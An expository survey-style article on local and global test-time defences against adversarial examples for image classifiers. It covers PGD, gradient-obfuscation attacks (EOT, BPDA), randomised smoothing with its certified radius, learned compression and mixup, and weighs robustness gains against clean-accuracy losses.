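# Local and global test-time defences against adversarial examples, and what they cost in clean accuracy

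## What test-time defences do, and what "local" and "global" mean

A test-time defence protects a trained image classifier against adversarial examples while it labels pictures, without changing its training. An adversarial example is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. Research groups around Battista Biggio and Christian Szegedy described such pictures in 2013. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) reports that an unprotected network of the common ResNet-50 type labels 80.55% of test pictures correctly before a standard attack and 0.00% after it.

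The best-established defence against adversarial examples is to train the classifier on attacked pictures, but this takes far more computation and makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary ones. Test-time defences are meant to protect the classifier without that training. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) sorts the more elaborate ones into two kinds: input purification, which alters the picture before it reaches the classifier, and model adaptation, which alters the classifier's parameters or internal activity at test time. Simpler defences just add some noise or rotate the picture a little. Because nothing marks a picture as ordinary or attacked when it arrives, all these defences risk doing to ordinary pictures whatever they do to attacked ones.

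### How an attack works

Write a picture as a list x of d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The classifier f turns x into one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its label. If y is the true label, an attack succeeds when it finds a perturbation δ with

argmaxₖ fₖ(x + δ) ≠ y,  where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵈ.

The middle condition is the budget. The ℓ∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single number in the list, so the attacker may change every number at once but none by more than ε. Most of these experiments use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where ε is usually 8/255. Each of the 3,072 numbers in a picture may then change by up to 8 brightness levels out of 255. Real attackers need not respect any such limit. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede this in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*,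 but defend the budget by arguing that a classifier that fails even against these limited attacks will almost certainly fail under more realistic threats.

Finding δ is an optimisation problem, and the usual tool is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Let L be the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's scores move away from the true label. One step, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is

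xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)) ).

The gradient ∇ₓL gives the direction in which to change each number in the picture to raise the loss. The attack keeps only the sign, moves every number by the step size α in that direction, and then applies Π, which pulls back any number that has left the budget. Take a pixel whose red value is 100, with a budget of 8 levels and a step of 2. If the gradient stays positive, the value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, then stays at 108 because Π undoes any further increase. If the sign then flips, the value drops to 106. The fast gradient sign method is an older, weaker attack that takes a single step with α = ε.

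PGD can miss the worst perturbation because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures and found that the peaks it reached were nearly the same height, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks will not do much better. But these networks had usable gradients. Many test-time defences first pass the input through a step that has no usable gradient or that changes at random between runs, and PGD then fails for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Even for ordinary networks, the step size and the choice of loss affect the result. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, therefore combined two self-adjusting versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning, and proposed it as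 the minimum test for any new defence.

Adversarial training puts the attack inside the training loop. Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss small. Mądry and colleagues looked instead for parameters that make the average worst-case loss small:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over permitted δ of L(f(x + δ), y) ].

In practice, PGD supplies the inner maximum for each training picture. Adversarial training has held up against stronger attacks better than almost any other defence, but it lowers clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models on a public leaderboard were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on unmodified pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a closely related design. The most robust model on that leaderboard classifies 93.6% of unmodified pictures correctly, and 75.28% under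 AutoAttack.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test pictures that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. Measured robust accuracy is always an upper bound, because a better attack might fool the classifier on pictures where this one failed. The static model is the classifier without its test-time defence, and it may be ordinarily or adversarially trained.

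### What the attacker knows

An oblivious attacker does not know that a defence exists and computes the perturbation on the static model. An adaptive attacker knows the defence in full and targets the static model and the defence together. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) adds that an adaptive attack comes after the defender has completely specified the defence, and that the attacker can adapt again if the defender then changes anything.

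Carlini and colleagues consider only the second attacker worth defending against. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when everyone knows how it works. A defender may still keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can extract it by querying the system. Random numbers drawn afresh for each picture meet these conditions, but a fixed random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one. They regard resistance to an oblivious attacker as a bare minimum that gives no indication of how the defence will fare later. Experimenters still report it, partly because it is much easier to test.

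### Local and global structure

PGD uses only local structure, meaning the gradient of the loss and the decision boundary near one picture. The decision boundary is the surface in the space of all pictures where the label changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017), in *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, measured the curvature of this boundary near 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for two small networks. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and sharply curved in a few.

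Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, took 100 CIFAR-10 pictures and searched for the nearest point on the decision boundary, then for the nearest point in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on. The distance grew slowly, and for an ordinarily trained network the perturbations became visible only after about the fiftieth direction. Adversarial examples are therefore common enough that a small nudge may not avoid them, and an attacker who finds one direction blocked has dozens of others at nearly the same distance. Adversarial training moved the boundary farther away and flattened it.

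Global structure covers how the classifier behaves between distant pictures, the shape of the whole region it assigns to a class, and how natural pictures are distributed among all possible arrangements of pixels. Fawzi and colleagues studied this too, with a network trained on ImageNet. For each of 1,000 pairs of pictures with the same predicted label, they found a continuous path between the two along which the label never changed. A random blend of two such pictures kept the label about 80% of the time, but blends of five or more usually lost it.

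The two kinds of structure are connected. Fawzi and colleagues collected the most sharply curved directions around 100 training pictures and found that the boundary was also sharply curved along them near pictures they had not used. Adversarial perturbations lay largely within the 200 strongest of these shared directions. The part inside had 0.60 to 0.64 of the perturbation's length, compared with 0.25 for random noise and about 0.10 for the difference between two natural pictures. Moving from one photograph towards another therefore mostly avoids the directions in which the network is fragile. The networks were small and are now old, but this gives some reason to think that other pictures might help a defender in a way that noise does not.

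The terms "local" and "global" come from *Mixup Inference* (Pang, Xu and Zhu, 2019), which bases a defence on the contrast between the "locality" of adversarial perturbations and the "globality" of the model's predictions. An attacker tunes a perturbation to work in the area around one image, so it should no longer work if the defence moves the image far away in an unpredictable direction. According to the paper, adding noise provides only local randomness, because the noisy image stays close to the original and still contains the whole perturbation.

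Pang and colleagues use "local" and "global" to describe where a defence gets its information, but later papers use the words in other ways. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024) finds no agreed definition of "global robustness". In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021), local robustness means that the label is constant within a small ball around one point, and global robustness requires something similar of all pairs of nearby points. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) calls a classifier globally robust if its scores change little between any two neighbouring inputs in a region. In *DiffPAD* (2024), a "global" attack is one that may alter the whole image rather than just a patch.

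On that reading, a defence is local if its output depends only on the input, points near it or simple transformations of it, and the classifier's response to these. It is global if it also uses other inputs, a learned model of the data, or statistics of the classifier over whole classes or datasets. This definition should count only what the defence adds to the classifier it protects. Otherwise every defence would be global, because every classifier has learned from thousands of images.

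### Four ways for a defence to be global

The most literal way is to mix other images into the input. Mixup inference averages the input with randomly chosen clean images and classifies the blends, so the prediction depends on the pool of clean images as well as on the input.

A defence can also update the classifier on a batch of unlabelled test pictures before labelling any of them, which researchers call transductive learning. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, describe this as a game in which the attacker perturbs the batch and the defender then trains on it. This order favours the defender because the attacker must choose the perturbations without knowing any random numbers drawn during training. However, it also means that the defender learns from pictures the attacker has altered.

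Purification with a generative model, a network trained to produce realistic pictures, is also global, though less obviously. The defence receives only one picture at test time, but it uses what the model learned from a large collection of pictures to move the input back towards natural ones.

The remaining source of information is the classifier itself, examined over a whole dataset. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (Kulkarni and Weng, 2024) ranks a network's internal units by their importance to each class. When a picture arrives, the defence makes a first guess at its class and then silences the units that matter little to that class. This is based on the observation that successful attacks shift activity from the units important to the true class towards those important to the wrong one.

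A defence that classifies a hundred noisy versions of one picture and averages the results is still local, because all hundred lie around the same point and an attacker who has the picture can draw more from the same distribution. A hundred different photographs would add information that the input does not contain. The method in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles* (Lao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is local because it averages a network's internal features over slightly shifted copies of one image. The defences that Malik, Naseer and Khan (*Beyond False Stability*, 2026) study for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, are also local, even when the noise is several times larger than the attack. Kulkarni and Weng's defence mixes local and global methods, because its first guess comes from an average over noisy copies.

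The argument for global defences holds only to the extent that the attacker doesn't know the extra information they use, and the attacker often knows most of it. Croce and colleagues let the attacker see the stock of images if the defence fixes it in advance, and otherwise try to infer the distribution the images come from. The attacker also has the parameters of any auxiliary model, and may control one image in a batch or all of them. Only the fresh randomness stays hidden, and a local defence can use that too.

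### Counting gains and losses

A fair evaluation of a defence measures how much clean accuracy it loses and how much robust accuracy it gains under an adaptive attack, both relative to the static model. An oblivious test can give a badly wrong estimate of the robust accuracy gain.

Suppose an adversarially trained classifier labels 850 of 1,000 test pictures correctly, and 500 after a PGD attack. Adding a defence that only shifts the decision boundary a little, in no useful direction, reduces the number of clean pictures labelled correctly to 820. An oblivious tester reuses the perturbations computed on the static model, which had pushed 350 pictures across the old boundary, many of them only just. The shift happens to put 200 of these back on the right side and loses 20 of the 500 that had survived, so the tester counts 680 correct. An adaptive attacker instead runs PGD against the shifted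 boundary, which leaves 480 pictures correctly labelled.

| Invented example | Static model | With the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 85% | 82% |
| Robust accuracy, attack computed on the static model | 50% | 68% |
| Robust accuracy, attack computed on the model under test | 50% | 48% |

The oblivious test shows 18 points of robustness bought for 3 points of clean accuracy. In truth the defence has made both figures worse.

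Croce and colleagues re-examined a 2021 defence by Kang and colleagues, which adds a stabilising layer to an adversarially trained network. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, the network without this defence (the static network) had a robust accuracy of 53.9%. The defended network reached 60.9% against perturbations that AutoAttack had computed on the static network. But AutoAttack returns the original picture whenever it fails to fool the static network, so most of the pictures in that test were clean. When Croce and colleagues instead used perturbations that pushed the loss as high as possible on every picture, the defended network's robust accuracy fell to 52.2%, below that of the static network. They had still computed those perturbations on the static network, so an attack on the full defence might well lower accuracy further.

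Even in an adaptive test, both robust accuracies are upper bounds, and the defended model's is usually looser because a random or slow defence is harder to attack well. A gain of a point or two may therefore reflect a weaker attack rather than a more robust model. It helps to run several attacks, including those carried over from the static model, and to count a picture as correct only if the model classifies it correctly under all of them. The choice of static model also matters. If a defence lowers the clean accuracy of an adversarially trained network by 2 points, the total loss relative to an ordinary classifier is closer to 10 points, going by Bunzel's average. And a defence that raises an ordinary network's robust accuracy from 0% to 30% shows a large gain by the rule, but adversarial training alone had already reached 46% on CIFAR-10 in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues in 2017.

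## 2017–2019: transforming the input, or averaging over noise

Several research groups expected small changes to an image to disrupt an adversarial perturbation, which depends on exact pixel values, while leaving the content recognisable. JPEG compression, for example, discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and a perturbation is mostly fine detail. Cropping and resizing change where the perturbation falls on the network's input grid.

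Some attacks of the time were very brittle. In *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked the Inception-v3 network with DeepFool, which nudges a picture until it only just crosses the decision boundary. The network labelled 2.6% of the attacked pictures correctly, but 99.4% after they were enlarged from 330 to 331 pixels a side.

A transformation might also keep the attacker from computing a useful gradient. In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) argued that a median filter would be a weak defence because an attacker can compute gradients through it. They wanted transformations that had no usable gradient and were also random, so that the attacker would have to fool the classifier on a distribution of images instead of one.

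### Cropping, compression, quilting and padding

Guo and colleagues compared five transformations on ImageNet, using a ResNet-50 with a clean accuracy of about 76%. Three were simple. The first took 30 random square crops of the image, enlarged each to full size and averaged the predictions. The second reduced every colour value to three bits, which leaves eight levels. The third applied JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100.

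Total-variation minimisation is more elaborate. It keeps a random half of the pixels and rebuilds the smoothest picture that roughly agrees with them, by solving

minimise over z: ‖M ⊙ (z − x)‖₂ + λ · TV(z).

Here M is 1 for the pixels kept and 0 for the rest, and TV(z) is the sum of the differences between neighbouring rows and columns. A perturbation that changes sharply from pixel to pixel makes TV(z) large, so the minimisation removes most of it.

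Image quilting replaces each 5 × 5 patch of the picture with a similar one from a database of a million patches taken from training pictures, then hides the seams, so no pixel of the result comes from the attacker. Strictly speaking, quilting is a global defence, because its patches come from other pictures. The other four defences are local and, unlike mixup inference, keep the input close to the original.

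The original ResNet-50 classified quilted pictures poorly, so Guo and colleagues retrained it on transformed ones, which goes a little beyond a test-time defence. Clean accuracy was then 69.66% with quilting, 66.29% with total-variation minimisation and 65.41% with cropping, a loss of 6 to 11 points. They tested four attacks with perturbations whose ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) was about 6% of the picture's. Cropping kept 41% to 50% of pictures correctly labelled, total-variation minimisation 31% to 48%, and quilting 31% to 40%. But these attacks were oblivious, because the attackers had the retrained network but did not know about the transformation. The paper's most striking figure, that its best defence stopped 90% of black-box attacks, was measured against attackers who did not even have the retrained network.

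The defence that Xie and colleagues proposed needs no retraining. It enlarges a picture from 299 pixels a side to a random size of up to 330, then places it at a random position in a black frame of 331, which gives 12,528 possible results. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all their networks had labelled correctly, the defence reduced accuracy by between 0.7 and 2.7 points, depending on the network. The loss on ordinary test pictures may have been smaller, because there the defence could also correct some mistakes. Combined with an adversarially trained network, the method took second place in the defence track of a 2017 contest that *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes, scoring 0.924 against 0.773 for the adversarially trained network alone.

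Xie and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the random frame. Carlini and Wagner's iterative attack, computed on the undefended Inception-v3, left the defended network with 96.9% accuracy. An attacker who assumed one fixed size and position did no better, but one who attacked 21 fixed patterns at once reduced accuracy to 62.9%. Xie and colleagues took this figure as evidence of robustness under a very strong attack, and dismissed an attack on all 12,528 patterns as "computationally impossible". However, accuracy fell by a third when the attacker went from one pattern to 21, which suggests that more patterns would have lowered it further.

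The simplest random defence adds Gaussian noise, an independent random amount for each number in the picture, and takes a vote over several noisy copies. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) cites two earlier heuristics of this kind without guarantees, one by Cao and Gong and one by Liu and colleagues. The defender usually has to train the network on noisy pictures, because networks do poorly on noise that was absent from their training, and even then the noise lowers accuracy. With a standard deviation of σ = 0.25, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1, the ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues trained reached 67% on ImageNet, about 9 points below the ordinary ResNet-50 of Guo and colleagues.

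### How the attackers got through

Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner broke most of these defences in 2018. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* examined nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, including those of Guo and Xie. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which are useless for finding adversarial examples even though the examples still exist. A step like rounding can make the gradient missing or wrong, randomness can change it from run to run, and a very long computation can make it vanish or explode. The attacks defeated six of the seven defences completely and the seventh partly.

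Their answer to randomness was expectation over transformation, or EOT. Suppose the defence draws a random transformation t from a distribution T and classifies the transformed picture. The attacker cannot know the draw but does know T, and so can look for a perturbation that works on average:

maximise over permitted δ: E_{t∼T} [ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ].

T does not depend on δ, so the gradient of the average is the average of the gradients, and a handful of draws is enough to estimate it:

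∇_δ E_{t∼T} [ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] = E_{t∼T} [ ∇_δ L(f(t(x + δ)), y) ] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇_δ L(f(tᵢ(x + δ)), y).

At each PGD step, the attacker draws k new transformations, computes the gradient through each of them and the network, and updates the input using the average gradient.

Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the loss by 3 units under half of the transformations and lowers it by 1 unit under the other half. Brightening helps the attacker on average, but the gradient from a single random draw has the wrong sign half the time. The average of ten draws has the wrong sign only about 5% of the time, so the attacker can follow averaged gradients instead of fooling all 12,528 patterns one by one. The attack by Xie and colleagues failed because it used the same 21 patterns at every step, and the perturbation overfitted to them.

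For steps without a usable gradient the three authors introduced backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Let g be the transformation. By the chain rule,

∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) = J_g(x)ᵀ · ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x),

where J_g(x) is the matrix of derivatives of g. When g rounds colour values, these derivatives are zero almost everywhere, so the whole product is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But the right-hand factor, the classifier's own gradient, is intact. And since the defender wants g(x) to look like x, g behaves over larger distances much like a function that changes nothing, whose derivative matrix is the identity. The attacker therefore puts the identity in place of J_g:

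∇ₓ L(f(g(x)), y) ≈ ∇_z L(f(z), y), with z = g(x).

The attacker runs the picture through the real defence, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the original picture as if the defence had not changed it. This makes each step slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps.

Rounding also protects less than it seems to, because it erases most small changes but enlarges those that cross a threshold. Suppose the defence rounds to eight evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1. A value of 0.48 rounds to 0.43. If the attacker first raises the value by 8/255 to 0.51, it rounds to 0.57, so a change of 0.03 grows to 0.14. BPDA helps the attacker find changes that cross a threshold.

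The identity is the simplest substitute, but others can be used. Thermometer encoding, a defence by Buckman and colleagues, writes each colour value as a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp for the backward pass. The forward pass must still use the real defence. When they used a substitute in both passes, the attack failed entirely against one defence and was many times weaker against another.

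The attack on cropping needed only expectation over transformation (EOT), and the attacks on JPEG compression and bit-depth reduction needed only backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Total-variation minimisation and quilting are random and non-differentiable, so the attack on them averages BPDA's approximate gradient over many random draws of the transformation.

| Defence | Data and budget | Robust accuracy first reported | Re-measured |
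|---|---|---|---|
| Best transformation of Guo and colleagues | ImageNet, perturbation 1% as long as the picture (ℓ2) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random frame of Xie and colleagues, Inception-v3 | ImageNet, reported at 10/255, re-measured at about 8/255 | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10, about 8/255 | 80% | 30% |

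For the random frame, the attackers counted a success only if the classifier was wrong in all ten of ten runs. On ImageNet they also set themselves the harder task of steering each picture towards a randomly chosen wrong class, and still succeeded every time. The transformations of Guo and colleagues had therefore left the classifier as vulnerable as before, while lowering its clean accuracy by 6 to 11 points. Adding thermometer encoding to adversarial training reduced accuracy in the same tests from 47% to 30%, probably because the combined model had trained against a weak attack.

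In Xie and colleagues' own results, a single-step attack did better than two iterative ones. Following the gradient for many steps should work at least as well as following it for one, so the gradient was probably misleading. With 21 patterns, Inception-v3's accuracy was 32.8% under the single-step attack, 62.9% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, and 81.3% under DeepFool. The comparison is not quite fair, because the two iterative attacks look for the smallest perturbation that works rather than using up a fixed budget.

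### Randomised smoothing

EOT succeeds when one perturbation changes the outcome under most random draws. Gaussian noise provably limits how much a perturbation of a given length can do this. Lecuyer and colleagues proved the first such limit, and Li and colleagues improved it. Cohen and colleagues then found the exact limit and named the method randomised smoothing.

The smoothed classifier g returns the label that the base classifier f gives most often to noisy copies of the picture:

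g(x) = argmax_c P( f(x + η) = c ), where η ∼ N(0, σ²I).

Let A be the most frequent label, with probability pA, and B the runner-up, with probability pB. Write Φ(a) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a, and Φ⁻¹ for its inverse. The theorem is that g returns A for every picture x + δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R, where

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) ).

For the proof, think of the noisy copies as a round cloud centred on x. A perturbation moves the centre to x + δ and leaves the cloud's shape alone. The defender knows only that f gives label A to a share pA of the original cloud, and so must allow for the worst arrangement of labels that fits this fact. In that arrangement A occupies the places that lose the most weight when the cloud moves. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, these places fill one side of a flat boundary at right angles to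 δ. The problem now has a single dimension. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) from the centre, and the shift uses up ‖δ‖₂ of that distance, so the share of A after the shift is at least

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ ).

By the same reasoning, B's share is at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + ‖δ‖₂/σ ). A's share stays larger as long as its minimum exceeds B's maximum, and solving that inequality for ‖δ‖₂ gives R.

The proof assumes nothing about f, so a stronger attack cannot invalidate it. Cohen and colleagues also showed that the formula cannot be improved without knowing more about f, because for any longer perturbation, some classifier with the same pA and pB would change its label.

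If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(pA) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(pB) about −1.28, so R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64. A perturbation of length 0.32, half of R, leaves A with at least 74% of the vote, and one of length 0.64 could reduce that share to 50%.

This guarantee limits the perturbation's ℓ2 length, whereas most attacks on CIFAR-10 have an ℓ∞ budget. If an attacker changes all 3,072 numbers in a picture by 8/255, the perturbation has length √3072 × 8/255 ≈ 1.74, nearly three times the radius in the example. A radius of 0.64 covers an ℓ∞ budget of just under 3/255. Covering 8/255 with σ = 0.5 would require over 99.97% of the noisy copies to agree. With σ = 1, about 96% would have to agree, but the noise hides much of the picture.

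Nobody can compute pA exactly for a neural network, so the defender estimates it. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies of each image to guess the leading label and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on pA with 99.9% confidence, then set pB to one minus that bound. This took 15 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. The number of copies also limits the certified radius, which cannot go much beyond 4σ even if all 100,000 copies agree.

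Labelling a picture without computing a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet, but the classifier declined to answer for 12% of pictures because the vote was too close. An attacker can exploit this by looking for a perturbation inside the certified radius that brings the vote near a tie, so that the classifier may decline to answer even though the label does not change.

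### Clean accuracy against radius

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least r. Unlike measured robust accuracy, it is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Undefended classifiers often have almost no accuracy left under an ℓ2 attack of length 0.5, so a certified accuracy of 49% at that radius is a real gain.

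More noise gives a larger certified radius but destroys more of the image. On ImageNet, with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues obtained 67% clean accuracy and 49% certified accuracy at radius 0.5. With σ = 0.5 they obtained 57% clean and 37% certified at radius 1, and with σ = 1 they obtained 44% clean and 12% certified at radius 3. Within an ℓ2 radius of 1, an attacker could change a single pixel by 255 levels, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each.

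Much of the loss in accuracy comes from running a classifier on noisy images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) put a denoising network in front of an existing classifier without retraining it. The certificate still holds because the theorem treats the two networks together as f. But the denoisers of the time were not good enough, and on ImageNet the combination reached only 60% clean accuracy and 33% certified accuracy at radius 0.5.

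*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) used a diffusion model instead. Such a model learns to recover a picture x from √α·x + √(1−α)·noise, where a smaller α means more noise. Multiplying a noisy input x + η by √α gives a mixture of this form when σ², the variance of η, equals (1 − α)/α. The defender therefore picks the matching α, scales the noisy input by √α, runs the denoiser once and classifies the result.

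| σ, on ImageNet | Clean, Cohen and colleagues | Clean, diffusion denoiser | Certified at 0.5, denoiser | Certified at 1, denoiser | Certified at 3, denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 0% |
| 1 | 44% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 13.1% |

The zeros are mostly due to the cap on the radius. The classifier behind the denoiser had a clean accuracy of 88.6% without a defence, and smoothing lowered this by about 6 points at the lowest noise level and nearly 29 at the highest. On CIFAR-10, a classifier's clean accuracy fell from 97.9% to 88.1%, 77.0% and 49.5% at the same three levels. The last figure is for σ = 1, roughly the noise needed to cover an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

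The diffusion model adds global information to a local defence. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from that, because Carlini and colleagues also used a stronger classifier trained on more data. They ran a fairer test on CIFAR-10, using a denoiser and a classifier trained only on that dataset. Clean accuracy was 83.8% and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 55.7%, compared with 75% and 43% for Cohen and colleagues. The classifiers still had different designs, but a good part of the gain seems to come from the denoiser.

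Running the diffusion model through its usual series of random steps made the images sharper but the classifier less accurate. Each step adds new noise and then new detail, and at high noise levels some of that detail belonged to a different kind of object. A single step gave a blurry image that was more faithful to the original. Other researchers have used diffusion models to purify inputs without a certificate of robustness.

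### Smoothing in 2025 and 2026

The certificate still holds, but *LipNeXt* (2026) reports that it takes thousands to tens of thousands of network runs per picture, and argues that a guarantee with even a 0.1% chance of error is unsuitable where security is critical. It instead proposes a network whose design limits how fast the output can change, which gives a guarantee without sampling but requires building and training a new classifier. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) and *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) look for certificates that need less computation. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) addresses the mismatch between denoised pictures and the ones a classifier has trained on. This mismatch lowers clean accuracy. When Carlini and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifier a little further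 on denoised pictures, clean accuracy rose from 88.1% to 91.2%.

A defender can also easily lose the guarantee by accident, for example by discarding the noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and counting only the confident votes. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that the usual formula can then certify a radius within which the label changes. The proof relies on the share of all noisy copies that receive label A, but filtering replaces this with the share among the copies kept, and an attacker who alters the picture also changes which copies are kept.

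Suppose the filter keeps one copy in ten, and 90% of those go to A and 10% to B. With σ = 0.5, the usual formula again gives 0.64. The correct calculation uses the shares of all copies, 9% for A and 1% for B, and gives a radius of about 0.25. Khilji and colleagues also found label changes inside the claimed radius for a confidence filter that other researchers had released. Some filters are harmless, such as one that keeps every copy inside a fixed convex region.

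### Compression that is harder to attack

Compression has returned as a defence, with neural networks in place of JPEG. Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *Keep It Real*, compressed and restored ImageNet images before passing them to a ResNet-50, and attacked the whole system. With JPEG, accuracy was 70.30% on clean images and 0.24% under their best attack at a budget of 8/255.

Hyperprior, a learned compression method, at first seemed almost fully robust, with 78.84% accuracy under PGD at 4/255, about the same as its clean accuracy. The attackers then trained a second network to imitate Hyperprior and used that network's gradient in the backward pass, as in BPDA, which reduced accuracy to 0.98%. PGD had done about as well with random numbers as with Hyperprior's own gradient, so that gradient contained almost no useful information.

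Methods that restore realistic pictures did better. Restored pictures are realistic if, taken together, they are statistically hard to distinguish from natural ones, even if details such as the exact texture of some leaves are invented. Räber and colleagues tested this with CRDR, a compression network with an adjustable degree of realism. Moving from the low to the high setting raised clean accuracy from 46.02% to 61.72% and robust accuracy at 4/255 from 16.30% to 34.50%. The loss surface was about equally rough at both settings, which is some evidence that realism does more than hide the gradient. However, it was about six times rougher than for the bare classifier, so PGD probably had difficulty with both.

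Those attacks used ten PGD steps. With more steps, on 5,000 pictures, the high setting held up much less well:

| PGD steps | Robust accuracy at 4/255 | Robust accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.10% | 24.36% |
| 50 | 23.30% | 10.86% |
| 100 | 20.84% | 8.86% |
| 400 | 19.22% | 6.46% |

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism gives genuine protection, and at 4/255 the figures level off well above zero. But CRDR lowers clean accuracy by some 17 points, judging by the 78.73% that the same ResNet-50 reaches behind Hyperprior, which barely alters the picture. An adversarially trained network in their comparison had a similar clean accuracy, 62.42%, and kept 33.20% at 4/255 under a ten-step attack. More steps would lower that figure too, though probably by much less, because adversarially trained networks usually have usable gradients.

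This is not quite a success for local defences either, because JPEG, which uses only the input, collapsed. CRDR has learned from other photographs how to fill in what it discards, so it is closer to purification with a generative model. Learning from photographs alone was not enough, since Hyperprior and ELIC had also done so. Neither has a realism setting, and ELIC kept 4.98% at 8/255. When Räber and colleagues put CRDR in front of eleven classifiers that were already robust, accuracy fell for all of them.

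## 2019–2020: mixing the input with other images

Mixup inference dilutes the attacker's pixels by blending them with random clean images, whereas image quilting replaced them with patches of other photographs. Mixup inference works best with classifiers trained on blended images, a method called mixup training.

### Training on blended pictures

Ordinary training adjusts a network only at the training pictures and leaves its behaviour between them open. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, trained networks on blends of two random training pictures, and blended the labels in the same proportion:

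x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ,  ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ.

Each label y is a list with a 1 for the right class and a 0 for every other. A pixel-by-pixel blend of 70% cat picture and 30% dog picture therefore has the label 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. The ratio λ is drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution. When α = 1, all ratios between 0 and 1 are equally likely. A small α keeps most blends close to one of the two originals, and as α approaches 0, the method approaches ordinary training.

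If a network learns this task perfectly, its scores change linearly from the first label to the second as one training picture fades into another. Zhang and colleagues expected this to reduce erratic predictions away from the training data. They tested two CIFAR-10 networks, one trained with mixup and one without, on blends of two pictures and counted a miss whenever the predicted label belonged to neither picture. The mixup-trained network missed less often and had smaller gradients between pictures.

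Mixup also makes networks more accurate on ordinary pictures. It lowered the error of a small residual network from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10, and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The improvement comes partly from blending the labels. In a separate set of CIFAR-10 runs, ordinary training gave an error of 5.53%, blending only the pictures gave 5.17%, and blending the labels as well gave 4.24%.

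*A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) calls mixup "global" because it applies one ratio to every pixel, unlike CutMix, which pastes a patch of one picture into another. Pang and colleagues use the word in a different sense.

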